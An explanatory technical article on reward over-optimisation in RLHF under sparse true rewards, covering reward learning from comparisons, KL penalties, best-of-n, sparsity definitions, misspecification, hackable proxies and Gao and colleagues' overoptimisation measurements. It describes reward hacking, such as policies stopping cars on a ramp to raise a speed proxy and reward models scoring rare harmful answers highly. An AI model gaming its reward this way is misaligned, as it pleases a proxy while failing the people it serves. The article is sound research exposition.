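# Reward over-optimisation when the true reward is sparse

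## How a reward is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People pick the better of two outputs, a separate model learns to predict their picks, and the AI system then trains to score well with that model. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and ChatGPT made it famous. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as one of several stages in training a current language model, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

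The learned score is a proxy for what people want. Optimising hard for it can raise the score while the real result gets worse, which is called over-optimisation. The risk is greater when the true reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero for almost everything the system might do. The reasons for this depend on how the score is learned and how training uses it.

### Policy, reward and return

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. Many set-ups discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1.

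Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat whose target is 70 degrees Fahrenheit. The state is the room temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A trajectory of 65, 67, 69 and 71 degrees has rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, so its return is 2 without discounting, or about 1.54 with γ = 0.9. Training changes the policy to raise the average return over many trajectories.

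For a language model, the prompt is the state, the whole answer usually counts as a single action, and a single undiscounted reward comes at the end. Below, y is one complete output, either an answer or a trajectory, and r(y) is its score.

### Why people learn a reward at all

A thermostat's reward is easy to write down, but it is very hard to write one for scrambling an egg or cleaning a table in terms of a robot's sensor readings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from this difficulty. If the reward is a simple formula that only roughly captures the task, the agent often satisfies the formula without doing what the person wanted. Demonstrations help only when a human can perform the task, which rules them out for many robots with non-human bodies. A person could in principle score everything the agent does, but the agent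 may need thousands of hours of practice, which is too much to score.

Learning a reward model avoids all three obstacles, since people only need to recognise good behaviour, and need to look at very little of what the agent does. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. For the Atari video games, 5,000 labels cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about 25 dollars.

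The drawback is that the agent now trains on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true reward, which measures what people want. The general hazard is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

### The training loop

A policy, untrained at first, acts in the environment, and the software cuts clips of one or two seconds from its trajectories. A person compares two clips and marks one as better, marks them as equally good, or marks them as impossible to compare, in which case the software drops the pair. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict rewards from the accumulated choices, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the sum of those predicted rewards. The changed policy produces new clips for people to compare, and the process repeats. In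 the system of Christiano and colleagues, all of these steps run at the same time.

The method worked well on simulated robots, where training with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as training on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, made by a program that could see the true reward, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success. Results on Atari games were less consistent. Collecting comparisons throughout training also matters. When the researchers collected them only at the start, the reward model captured just part of the task, and some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, which led to extremely long volleys.

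Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the loop to text. They started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. People read a passage with four possible continuations and picked the best. The reward model began as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. The original language model served as the reference policy, which is the starting point for optimisation and the point from which the trained model's distance is measured. For style, 5,000 of these choices were enough. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% when it was vivid description.

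### From choices to scores

To turn choices into numbers, both teams used a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model, or its extension to more than two options. Write R(A) for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. The model sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers one option to the other depends only on the difference between their total rewards. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

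For example, a person might compare two thermostat clips. In clip A, the room warms up to the target, and the reward model gives the clip's four steps rewards of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, which add up to 2.0. In clip B, the room stays cold and its rewards add up to 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82.

The reward model then trains to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the cross-entropy

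$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \big[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

where μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0 if the person chose A, the other way round if the person chose B, and both are one half for a tie. If the person did choose A in the example, the pair adds about 0.20 to the loss, and the scores hardly need to change. If the person chose B, it adds about 1.70, and training pulls the two sums towards each other more than four times as hard. A tie pulls them together as well, since its share of the loss is smallest when the sums are equal.

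People sometimes choose the wrong clip even when the other is far better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted probability that a person prefers a given clip cannot exceed 0.95.

### What the comparisons leave open

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the comparisons cannot be used to determine where zero lies. With language models, people compare answers to one prompt at a time, so a different constant could be added to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted choice. A score of 3 therefore means only that the reward model estimates the answer to be better than another answer to the same prompt with a score of 1, and both answers could still be bad.

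In principle, comparisons reveal the scale of the reward, because how often people pick the weaker clip depends on the size of the gap between the scores. Doubling all the scores in the thermostat example would move the predicted preference from 0.82 to 0.95. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that if people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and each pair is compared infinitely many times, comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward completely, including its zero point, for every step that can occur. The proof allows comparisons between a single step and an empty clip, which no labeller will ever see. If people never err, however, the data contain only an ordering, and any positive multiple of the reward fits equally well.

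Real comparison data falls far short of the ideal. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their questions to several labellers, and nobody's mistakes follow the formula exactly. Engineers therefore set the zero and the scale by convention. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the scores so that outputs of the reference policy had mean 0 and variance 1, and Christiano and colleagues did much the same.

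Labellers' choices can also simply differ from what the designers wanted them to choose. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, although the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. The problem was in the labellers' choices, which the reward model had learned well enough.

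### Optimising against the score

Suppose the reward model is finished and the only aim is a high score. The best policy then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, and this holds even for a perfect reward. A language model that gives one answer for ever is of little use. The standard remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

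$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy π from the reference policy. The divergence is calculated by drawing outputs from π, taking the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under π than under the reference policy, and averaging the results. It is measured in nats and is zero when the policies are identical. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for cheerful text. At 10 nats, a typical output is about 22,000 times more probable than it was under the reference policy. They used the penalty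 partly to keep the text varied and coherent, and partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model, trained on the reference policy's outputs, could still be trusted.

The penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z minus β times the divergence between π and π*. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π is π*, so π* maximises the objective. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The solution holds wherever the reward comes from, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a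 Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies it to rewards from automatic checkers.

A made-up case with three possible answers shows the formula at work.

| Answer | Proxy score r | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 70% | 41% | 10% |
| Less common | 1 | 29% | 47% | 31% |
| Rare | 3 | 1% | 12% | 59% |
| KL divergence from reference | | 0 nats | 0.3 nats | 2.2 nats |

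Halving β raises the rare answer's probability from 12% to 59%. The increase is the same whether the answer deserves its reward of 3 or the reward model scored it wrongly.

The solution depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The missing scale therefore affects how far the policy moves from the reference policy. The missing zero point has no effect, because a constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels in Z. An output that the reference policy never produces keeps a probability of zero however high its score.

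In practice, training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could compute the optimum for a test task with a known reward. After two million sampled continuations, their policy still fell clearly short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap.

### Best-of-n

The simplest optimiser, best-of-n, does not train the policy. It draws n outputs from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling, a close relative that Lambert calls the most basic RLHF technique, then trains the policy on the outputs selected using the reward model. In the three-answer case, best-of-4 returns the rare answer about 4% of the time and best-of-100 about 63% of the time, which is the chance that the rare answer appears at least once among the n outputs.

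Best-of-n also moves the output distribution by a known amount. Rank all possible outputs by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If there are no ties, the kept output has rank u with density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence is about 0.6 nats for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100. It grows only with the logarithm of n, so the number of draws needed rises quickly as the divergence increases. Reaching 10 nats, the setting for cheerful text, would take about 60,000 draws for every answer kept. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem when they estimated the optimal policy by drawing and reweighting samples, which required too many samples at the larger divergences their trained policies reached.

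## What makes a reward sparse

Researchers use "sparse" in several senses and sometimes describe the same reward in opposite ways. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, describes the single score for a chat reply in RLHF as dense. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) calls the same arrangement inherently sparse, because the reward comes only at the end of the sequence. Both descriptions fit, since nearly every reply gets an informative score but gets it only once.

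### Four meanings of the word

In the most literal sense, a reward is sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions, which is how Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) quantifies sparsity by representing the environment as a graph whose edges are the possible moves between states. It defines reward density as the share of edges that give more than the usual base reward. In one example, 3 of 101 edges do, so the density is about 0.03.

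A terminal reward comes once, at the end of an episode or answer. The term describes only the reward's timing, so the reward may be high on most attempts or on almost none.

A reward can also be sparse because the current policy rarely succeeds. How often it succeeds depends on the policy as well as the task, since a larger model may routinely solve a problem that a small model solves once in 1,000 attempts.

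Finally, some authors call a reward sparse when it depends on only a few of the many features of an output. A diner who cares only about price has a sparse reward in this sense, even if half the restaurants in town are cheap.

All of these differ from a shortage of human labels. A program can easily check a million answers to a mathematics problem, but if the model never solves the problem, every label is zero. Christiano and colleagues had the opposite situation in Pong, with few human labels but frequent points.

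Counting zero rewards is a poor way to judge how hard a task is. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a positive constant to every reward removes all the zeros but makes learning no easier. When Molinghen and Lenaerts disabled up to four unrewarded moves in their example, the reward density rose slightly, but an agent moving at random reached the goal less often.

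Arumugam and colleagues propose measuring information instead:

$$I(A; Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(Z \mid s)\big) \big]$$

Here Z is the return, and the formula gives how much, on average, knowing the action a changes the forecast of the return from state s. They call a task information-sparse if this quantity is close to zero for every policy that learning might start from. Adding a constant to the rewards does not change the quantity.

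### Four cases

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull to fetch a key before scoring any points. An agent pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far. The reward is not terminal, though, because a good player scores several times during the game.

A chess result is a terminal reward, but it is not rare between equal players, because each side wins a fair share of the games and every game gives a usable result. The reward for the exact answer to a hard mathematics problem is also terminal, and it is rare when the model seldom finds that answer.

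| Case | Zero at almost every step | Only at the end | Success is rare | Few features matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, untrained agent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (a few objects) |
| Chess between equal players | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (the result) |
| Exact answer to a hard mathematics problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (the final answer) |
| Chat reply graded once | Yes | Yes | No | No (accuracy, tone, length and more) |

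All four cases have the same entry in the first column, although they differ greatly in difficulty. The chat reply and the mathematics answer have the same timing but differ in how often a good result occurs and how much of the text affects that result.

### Late rewards and credit assignment

If a reward comes only at the end, the training method must determine which earlier actions earned it, which is called the credit assignment problem. According to Zhang, a language model's solution to an easy mathematics problem runs to about 500 tokens, and one to a hard competition problem can exceed 30,000. Common training methods give every token the same credit. If an agent uses tools over dozens of turns, one wrong call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as all the correct actions after it.

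Delay hurts learning even if the number of rewards stays the same. Molinghen and Lenaerts trained simulated agents to cross laser beams on the way to an exit, and added a reward for each first crossing. They then delayed this reward by up to four steps. Reward density was the same in every version, but the agents learned better policies the sooner the reward followed the crossing. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that the literature often confuses sparse rewards with delayed ones, and notes that delayed outcomes can be very frequent.

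Giving the reward late mostly increases the amount of data needed for training. If a terminal reward is correct, actions that raise the chance of success will, over enough attempts, receive more credit than actions that do not. The noise is large, but it averages out, and a bad result never receives a higher reward than a good one.

However, rewards that come late are often also rare, because long tasks give agents more chances to fail. Zhang cites a software-repair set-up in which agents took about 64 turns. If an agent handled each turn correctly 90% of the time and any mistake ruined the result, it would succeed about once in 850 attempts.

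### Exploration under a correct reward

A policy can fail to learn even from an accurate reward if none of its attempts earn any. Many language models are trained with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer scores zero, none is above the average, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Finding behaviour that earns any reward is called the exploration problem.

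Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, isolated the problem with a puzzle. A small language model (1.5 billion parameters) reads a list of connections in a star-shaped network and has to write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise. On stars with three branches of three nodes, the model began with a success rate of about 20% and learned the task with all four training methods they tried. On stars with ten branches of ten nodes, it began at zero and learned nothing with any of the four.

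Two of the four methods were designed to improve credit assignment or supply denser rewards. They estimate how much each step changes the chance of success by completing the answer many times from that step. Since every completion failed, every step had an estimated value of zero. When a stronger model that could often solve the puzzle generated the completions instead, the estimates were no longer all zero, but the small model still did not learn.

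The model did learn the hard version when an equal number of stars with five branches of five nodes were mixed in. The algorithm and the 0-or-1 reward were unchanged, so the reward had been adequate all along. The choice of easier puzzle mattered, because with two-branch stars in the mix, the model often explored only two branches before answering, which is too few for a star with ten.

Experiments with robots also suggest that the success rate matters. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave simulated robots a reward of −1 at every step until they reached a goal. This reward is never zero, but it is the same at every step, and they call it an extreme form of sparse reward. Without changing the goal or the reward, they varied how long a robot could try before a reset, which changed how often its untrained policy reached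 the goal by chance. Robots that reached the goal more often at the start learned better. The researchers settled on a rule of thumb of reaching the goal ten times in 20,000 steps, and used it to set up tasks on four real robots, which learned from camera images within two to three hours.

Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, worked out how quickly the difficulty grows in a simple mathematical model. An agent picks a number and gets a reward only if the number is near a target. Let d be the distance from its starting guess to the target, divided by a width that combines the size of the target with the randomness of the agent's choices. When d is well above 1, the average learning time is roughly proportional to

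$$\frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

Moving the start from d = 4 to d = 6 makes learning take about 9,000 times as long. With a dense reward that falls off smoothly with distance, learning time grows only with the logarithm of the distance. The same move would then increase learning time by about a tenth, if learning counts as finished within 0.1 of the target.

The researchers also added a small penalty for effort. Some agents then learned to do almost nothing, although reaching the target would have earned more reward. These agents had stopped at a poor local optimum, but an observer might wrongly conclude that the reward favoured idleness.

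A model can sometimes improve even from a very low success rate. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a language model completely solved less than 1% of its problems after a warm-up phase. It stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps with a 0-or-1 reward, then improved sharply. In *POPE* (2026), however, long training of a 4-billion-parameter model produced some reward on only about 6% of hard problems, and encouraging more varied choices of individual tokens did not make the rest solvable.

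Failed exploration and over-optimisation look different in training records. When exploration fails, the training reward stays low along with real performance, whereas in over-optimisation the training reward keeps rising after real performance stops improving. A low success rate alone is therefore not evidence that the reward is wrong. One way to check the reward is to see whether it gives a high score to a known success from elsewhere, such as an expert's solution.

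### Rewards that depend on few features

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested how the number of relevant features affects learning from comparisons. They used pictures of mushrooms with six features, such as colour, height and smell, each with three possible values. The true reward was a weighted sum in which one, three or all six features counted. A simulated labeller that never made mistakes compared pairs of mushrooms, and a linear reward model learned from the answers. The researchers then measured how much probability the learned reward gave to the mushrooms with the highest true reward.

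They compared ordinary comparisons with three richer kinds of question. The first also asked which mushroom was better on each feature. The second asked which features mattered, so that the software could swap the irrelevant ones between the two mushrooms and create extra training pairs with the same answer. The third combined both. Ordinary comparisons gave the least accurate rewards for a given number of examples, and the combined questions the most accurate. The advantage of the combined questions was largest when only one feature mattered. A study with 36 human participants, each answering 30 questions, found the same pattern.

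The experiment separates feature sparsity from the other problems unusually well. Each choice gets its reward immediately, so there is no credit to assign over time, and the researchers varied the number of examples independently of the number of relevant features. The results establish that richer questions help more when few features matter, but not that ordinary comparisons fail in that case.

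Success was also not rare when only one feature mattered. If all values are equally common, about one mushroom in three has the best value of a single relevant feature, but only one in 729 has the best value of all six features. The task is difficult because the reward model has to learn to ignore the other five features, and any weight it wrongly gives them can raise the score of a mushroom that is no better.

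### A task with one success in 1,000

Suppose a language model must prove a difficult theorem in ordinary prose. The true reward is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. The reference policy succeeds with probability p = 0.001 on each attempt, independently of the others. This is a stronger assumption than an average success rate of one in 1,000 across many theorems, which could also mean that the model always proves one theorem and never proves the other 999.

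Take first the case where the true reward is available during training. A group of eight attempts contains a valid proof only 0.8% of the time, so more than 99% of groups provide no signal. There is a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. If the whole proof counts as one action, the information measure of Arumugam and colleagues reduces to the uncertainty about whether an attempt will succeed:

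$$I = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a success rate of 0.1%, a pass-or-fail reward provides about 0.011 bits of information per attempt, compared with 0.72 bits at 20% and 1 bit at 50%. Learning is slow and takes many attempts, but any attempt that earns a reward is a real success.

That guarantee disappears when a reward model replaces the true reward. Among 10,000 attempts by the reference policy, about ten are valid proofs. The designers have only those ten successes for training the reward model, and they need some of them to test it. An attempt with a high score may be a valid proof, or it may be one of the 9,990 or so failures, scored wrongly. On a task with the same terminal reward and a success rate of one half, the designers would have about 5,000 examples of each kind, and they could check a high score against past examples much more easily. Credit assignment is equally hard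 in both tasks if the outputs are equally long, so it is the rarity of successes that makes a high score harder to trust on the proof task.

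## Misspecification and over-optimisation, defined and measured

A proxy reward is misspecified if it differs from the true reward in a way that matters for behaviour, such as by giving extra credit for a confident tone. Adding a constant to every score is not misspecification. A reward model can be misspecified even if nobody trains a policy on it. Over-optimisation is a stage of training in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls.

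*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a misspecified reward as a mixture:

$$r(y) = w\,q(y) + (1-w)\,s(y)$$

Here q is how acceptable the output really is, s is a spurious feature that earned approval in the comparisons, and w, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned. If s is the same for every output, training on r is as good as training on q. If acceptable outputs tend to have more of s, training may raise both for a while. Over-optimisation begins when the policy can increase s only by reducing q. If training stops early, the policy may never reach that point.

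Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted reward model has learned the quirks of its training comparisons and does badly on new comparisons from the same source, so a held-out test set reveals the problem. A reward model can pass that test and still be over-optimised, because training moves the policy towards outputs unlike any in the test set. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, relate the two by describing overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the real aim is to do well beyond it.

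Failed exploration is easier to tell apart, since it leaves the proxy reward low as well.

### Three kinds of misspecification

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts misspecified rewards into three kinds. In its main example, a city's goals are short commutes and gentle acceleration, which reduces carbon emissions.

- **Misweighting** means that the proxy includes the right goals in the wrong proportions. If it counts acceleration too lightly, a traffic controller will tolerate more emissions than the city would.
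- **Ontological misspecification** means that the proxy uses a different measure of the same idea, such as average speed in place of average commute time.
- **Scope misspecification** means that the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified proxies across four simulators, covering traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each proxy, they trained policy networks of very different sizes and measured the true reward. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks achieved less true reward than smaller ones. In four of those five, the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size.

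One of the sudden changes happened in a task where cars merge onto a highway. The proxy was average speed, and the true aim was a short average commute. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars they controlled, which slowed traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but it also made the average commute longer, because people on the ramp were stuck there.

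Misspecification was not always harmful. In *Riverraid*, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. As networks grew, the true reward fell for only one of the four misweighted proxies, but for three of the four ontological proxies and the one with the wrong scope. Nine hand-built examples are too few to show which kind of misspecification is generally worse.

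The amount of training mattered, as did the size of the network. When the proxy penalised jerky flying too lightly, the true reward in *Riverraid* at first rose with the proxy, then fell as training continued. The proxy's definition stayed the same throughout that run, which is why misspecification and over-optimisation need to be distinguished.

To check whether these proxies were poor ones, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 trajectories, once early in training and once at the highest proxy reward. Most of the correlations were positive, including some in cases where the true reward fell. They were generally lower after training, but still high. Very high correlations were associated with safe behaviour, and a later definition of reward hacking is based on correlation. But a positive correlation before training gives little assurance that optimising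 the proxy will not lower the true reward.

In all nine cases the researchers could calculate the true reward for every policy, which is how they saw it fall. Someone who observes real success once in 1,000 attempts would need far more attempts to notice the same fall.

### Unhackable proxies

Could a designer find a proxy that is imperfect but always safe to optimise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the question a precise form. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) its average return under the other. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

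$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot in a three-room house. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, this proxy is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms.

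The good result for the two-room proxy no longer holds if the robot can act randomly. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen, cleans the attic 90% of the time and ignores the bedroom. Its average proxy return is 0.9 and its average true return is 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy return rises to 1 and the true return falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward and does not give every policy the same return.

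The reason is that average return is linear in visit counts. The visit count F(s,a) of a policy is the discounted number of times it is expected to take action a in state s, and the return is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

We can treat a policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. A reward then ranks points by how far they lie in one direction. The visit counts of stochastic policies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so the points fill a solid region. If two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some small step from a point inside this region raises one reward, lowers the other, and ends at another policy. If the set of policies is finite, there may be no policy at the end of such a step.

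For a language model whose whole answer counts as one action, the visit count of an answer is its probability. In the theorem-proving task, any useful unhackable proxy must therefore give one score to all valid proofs and a single lower score to all failures. Suppose instead that the proxy gives 1 to a valid proof, 0 to gibberish and 0.01 to a neatly written proof that does not work. A policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise writes gibberish has an average proxy reward of 0.001. A policy that always writes the neat failure never succeeds, but its average proxy reward is 0.01, ten times as high.

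The highest-scoring policy under this proxy would still write valid proofs, so the flaw would do no harm with perfect optimisation. But reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are far from the best, which is why Skalse and colleagues count any harmful step, not just a bad final result. The lower the success rate, the less partial credit it takes for consistent failure to outscore occasional success.

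Their condition is very strict, as they acknowledge. A pair of policies counts as a problem even if training would never move from one to the other, and regardless of how much true reward is at stake. A proxy for washing dishes is technically hackable because some policy might solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no dishwashing robot is likely to learn that policy. Hackability means that harm is possible, and experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

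### Low error and high regret

A more modest hope is that a reward model with a small average error will produce a reasonably good policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Lukas, summarises a mathematical study, co-written by Skalse, of when this is true. The study measures a policy by its regret, which is its shortfall from the best possible return divided by the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so 0 is the best possible regret and 1 is the worst.

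The study calls a distribution of training data safe if *every* reward model with an average error below some tolerance ε leads to a policy with regret below some limit L. If the data give every possible state-action pair a nonzero probability, a small enough ε always makes them safe. But the required ε shrinks with the probability of the rarest pair, which for a language model is close to zero. If ε stays fixed, the data are unsafe when they include too few of the states and actions that some bad policy would produce.

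Outputs that make up one part in a million of the data can add at most a millionth of the largest possible error to the average error, however wrong their scores are. But a policy trained on those scores may produce little else. Lukas gives the example of a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can come in countless styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some of these styles will hardly ever appear in the training data, so the reward model can give one of them a high score with almost no increase in its average error. If there are enough such styles and they don't overlap, no data distribution is safe.

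A KL penalty does not remove the problem. The study proves that ordinary RLHF with the penalty is unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy produces rarely enough. Suppose one bad answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1.4 but correctly scores everything else 0. With β = 0.1, the formula for the penalised optimum multiplies the bad answer's relative weight by e^14, or about 1.2 million, so the optimal policy produces it 55% of the time. The reward model's average error under the reference policy is 0.0000014. The optimal policy's divergence from the reference policy is about 7 nats, no more than Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their experiments on style.

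These are worst-case results, as Lukas stresses. They show that a harmful reward model fits the data, but not how likely training is to find it. Neural networks often do much better than their worst case, and it is still unknown how many real failures have this cause.

### The all-zero proxy

When success is rare, a reward model does not need an exotic mistake to combine low error with high regret. Take the theorem-proving task, with its success rate of p = 0.001, and a proxy that gives every output a score of zero. It is exactly right about the 99.9% of outputs that fail and wrong by 1 about the rest, so its average error is

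$$0.999 \times 0 + 0.001 \times 1 = 0.001$$

By this measure it is excellent, but it gives the policy no guidance because every policy is optimal for it. That includes the reference policy, whose regret is 0.999 if the best policy always succeeds. With a KL penalty, the policy stays where it started.

Average error cannot distinguish a proxy that ranks policies perfectly from one that gives no guidance. A proxy that gives valid proofs 1 and all failures 0.001 also has an average error of about 0.001, since it is off by that amount on nearly every output. But it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, and training on it is as good as training on the true reward.

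The error tolerance would have to be below p to exclude the all-zero proxy. Such a tolerance is also hard to check, because a test set of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no valid proof, and the all-zero proxy makes no errors on such a set. The worst-case objection is also weaker here than it was against the cat emoji, because always predicting failure is about the simplest rule a model could learn from data in which nearly every attempt fails.

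The all-zero proxy is unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because a constant reward is unhackable with any other. It cannot cause over-optimisation, since no policy can raise its score. A training run on it would look like failed exploration, with the reward flat at zero, but better exploration would not help because even a valid proof would earn nothing. Scoring a known valid proof immediately reveals the fault.

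### The founding measurement

The theory does not determine how quickly over-optimisation sets in with an ordinary reward model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to measure this systematically for language models. Human judgements were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled pairs of answers by marking the one this "gold" reward model scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and held out another 10,000 for testing. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for its answers.

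They set the average gold score of the starting policy to 0 and the variance of the gold scores to 1, so a gold reward of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation. They measured how far the policy had moved by

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The square root is there because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Plotted against d, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold curves well:

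$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, α is how fast the true result improves at the start, and β is how fast the improvement wears off. Both constants differ between methods and between reward models, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

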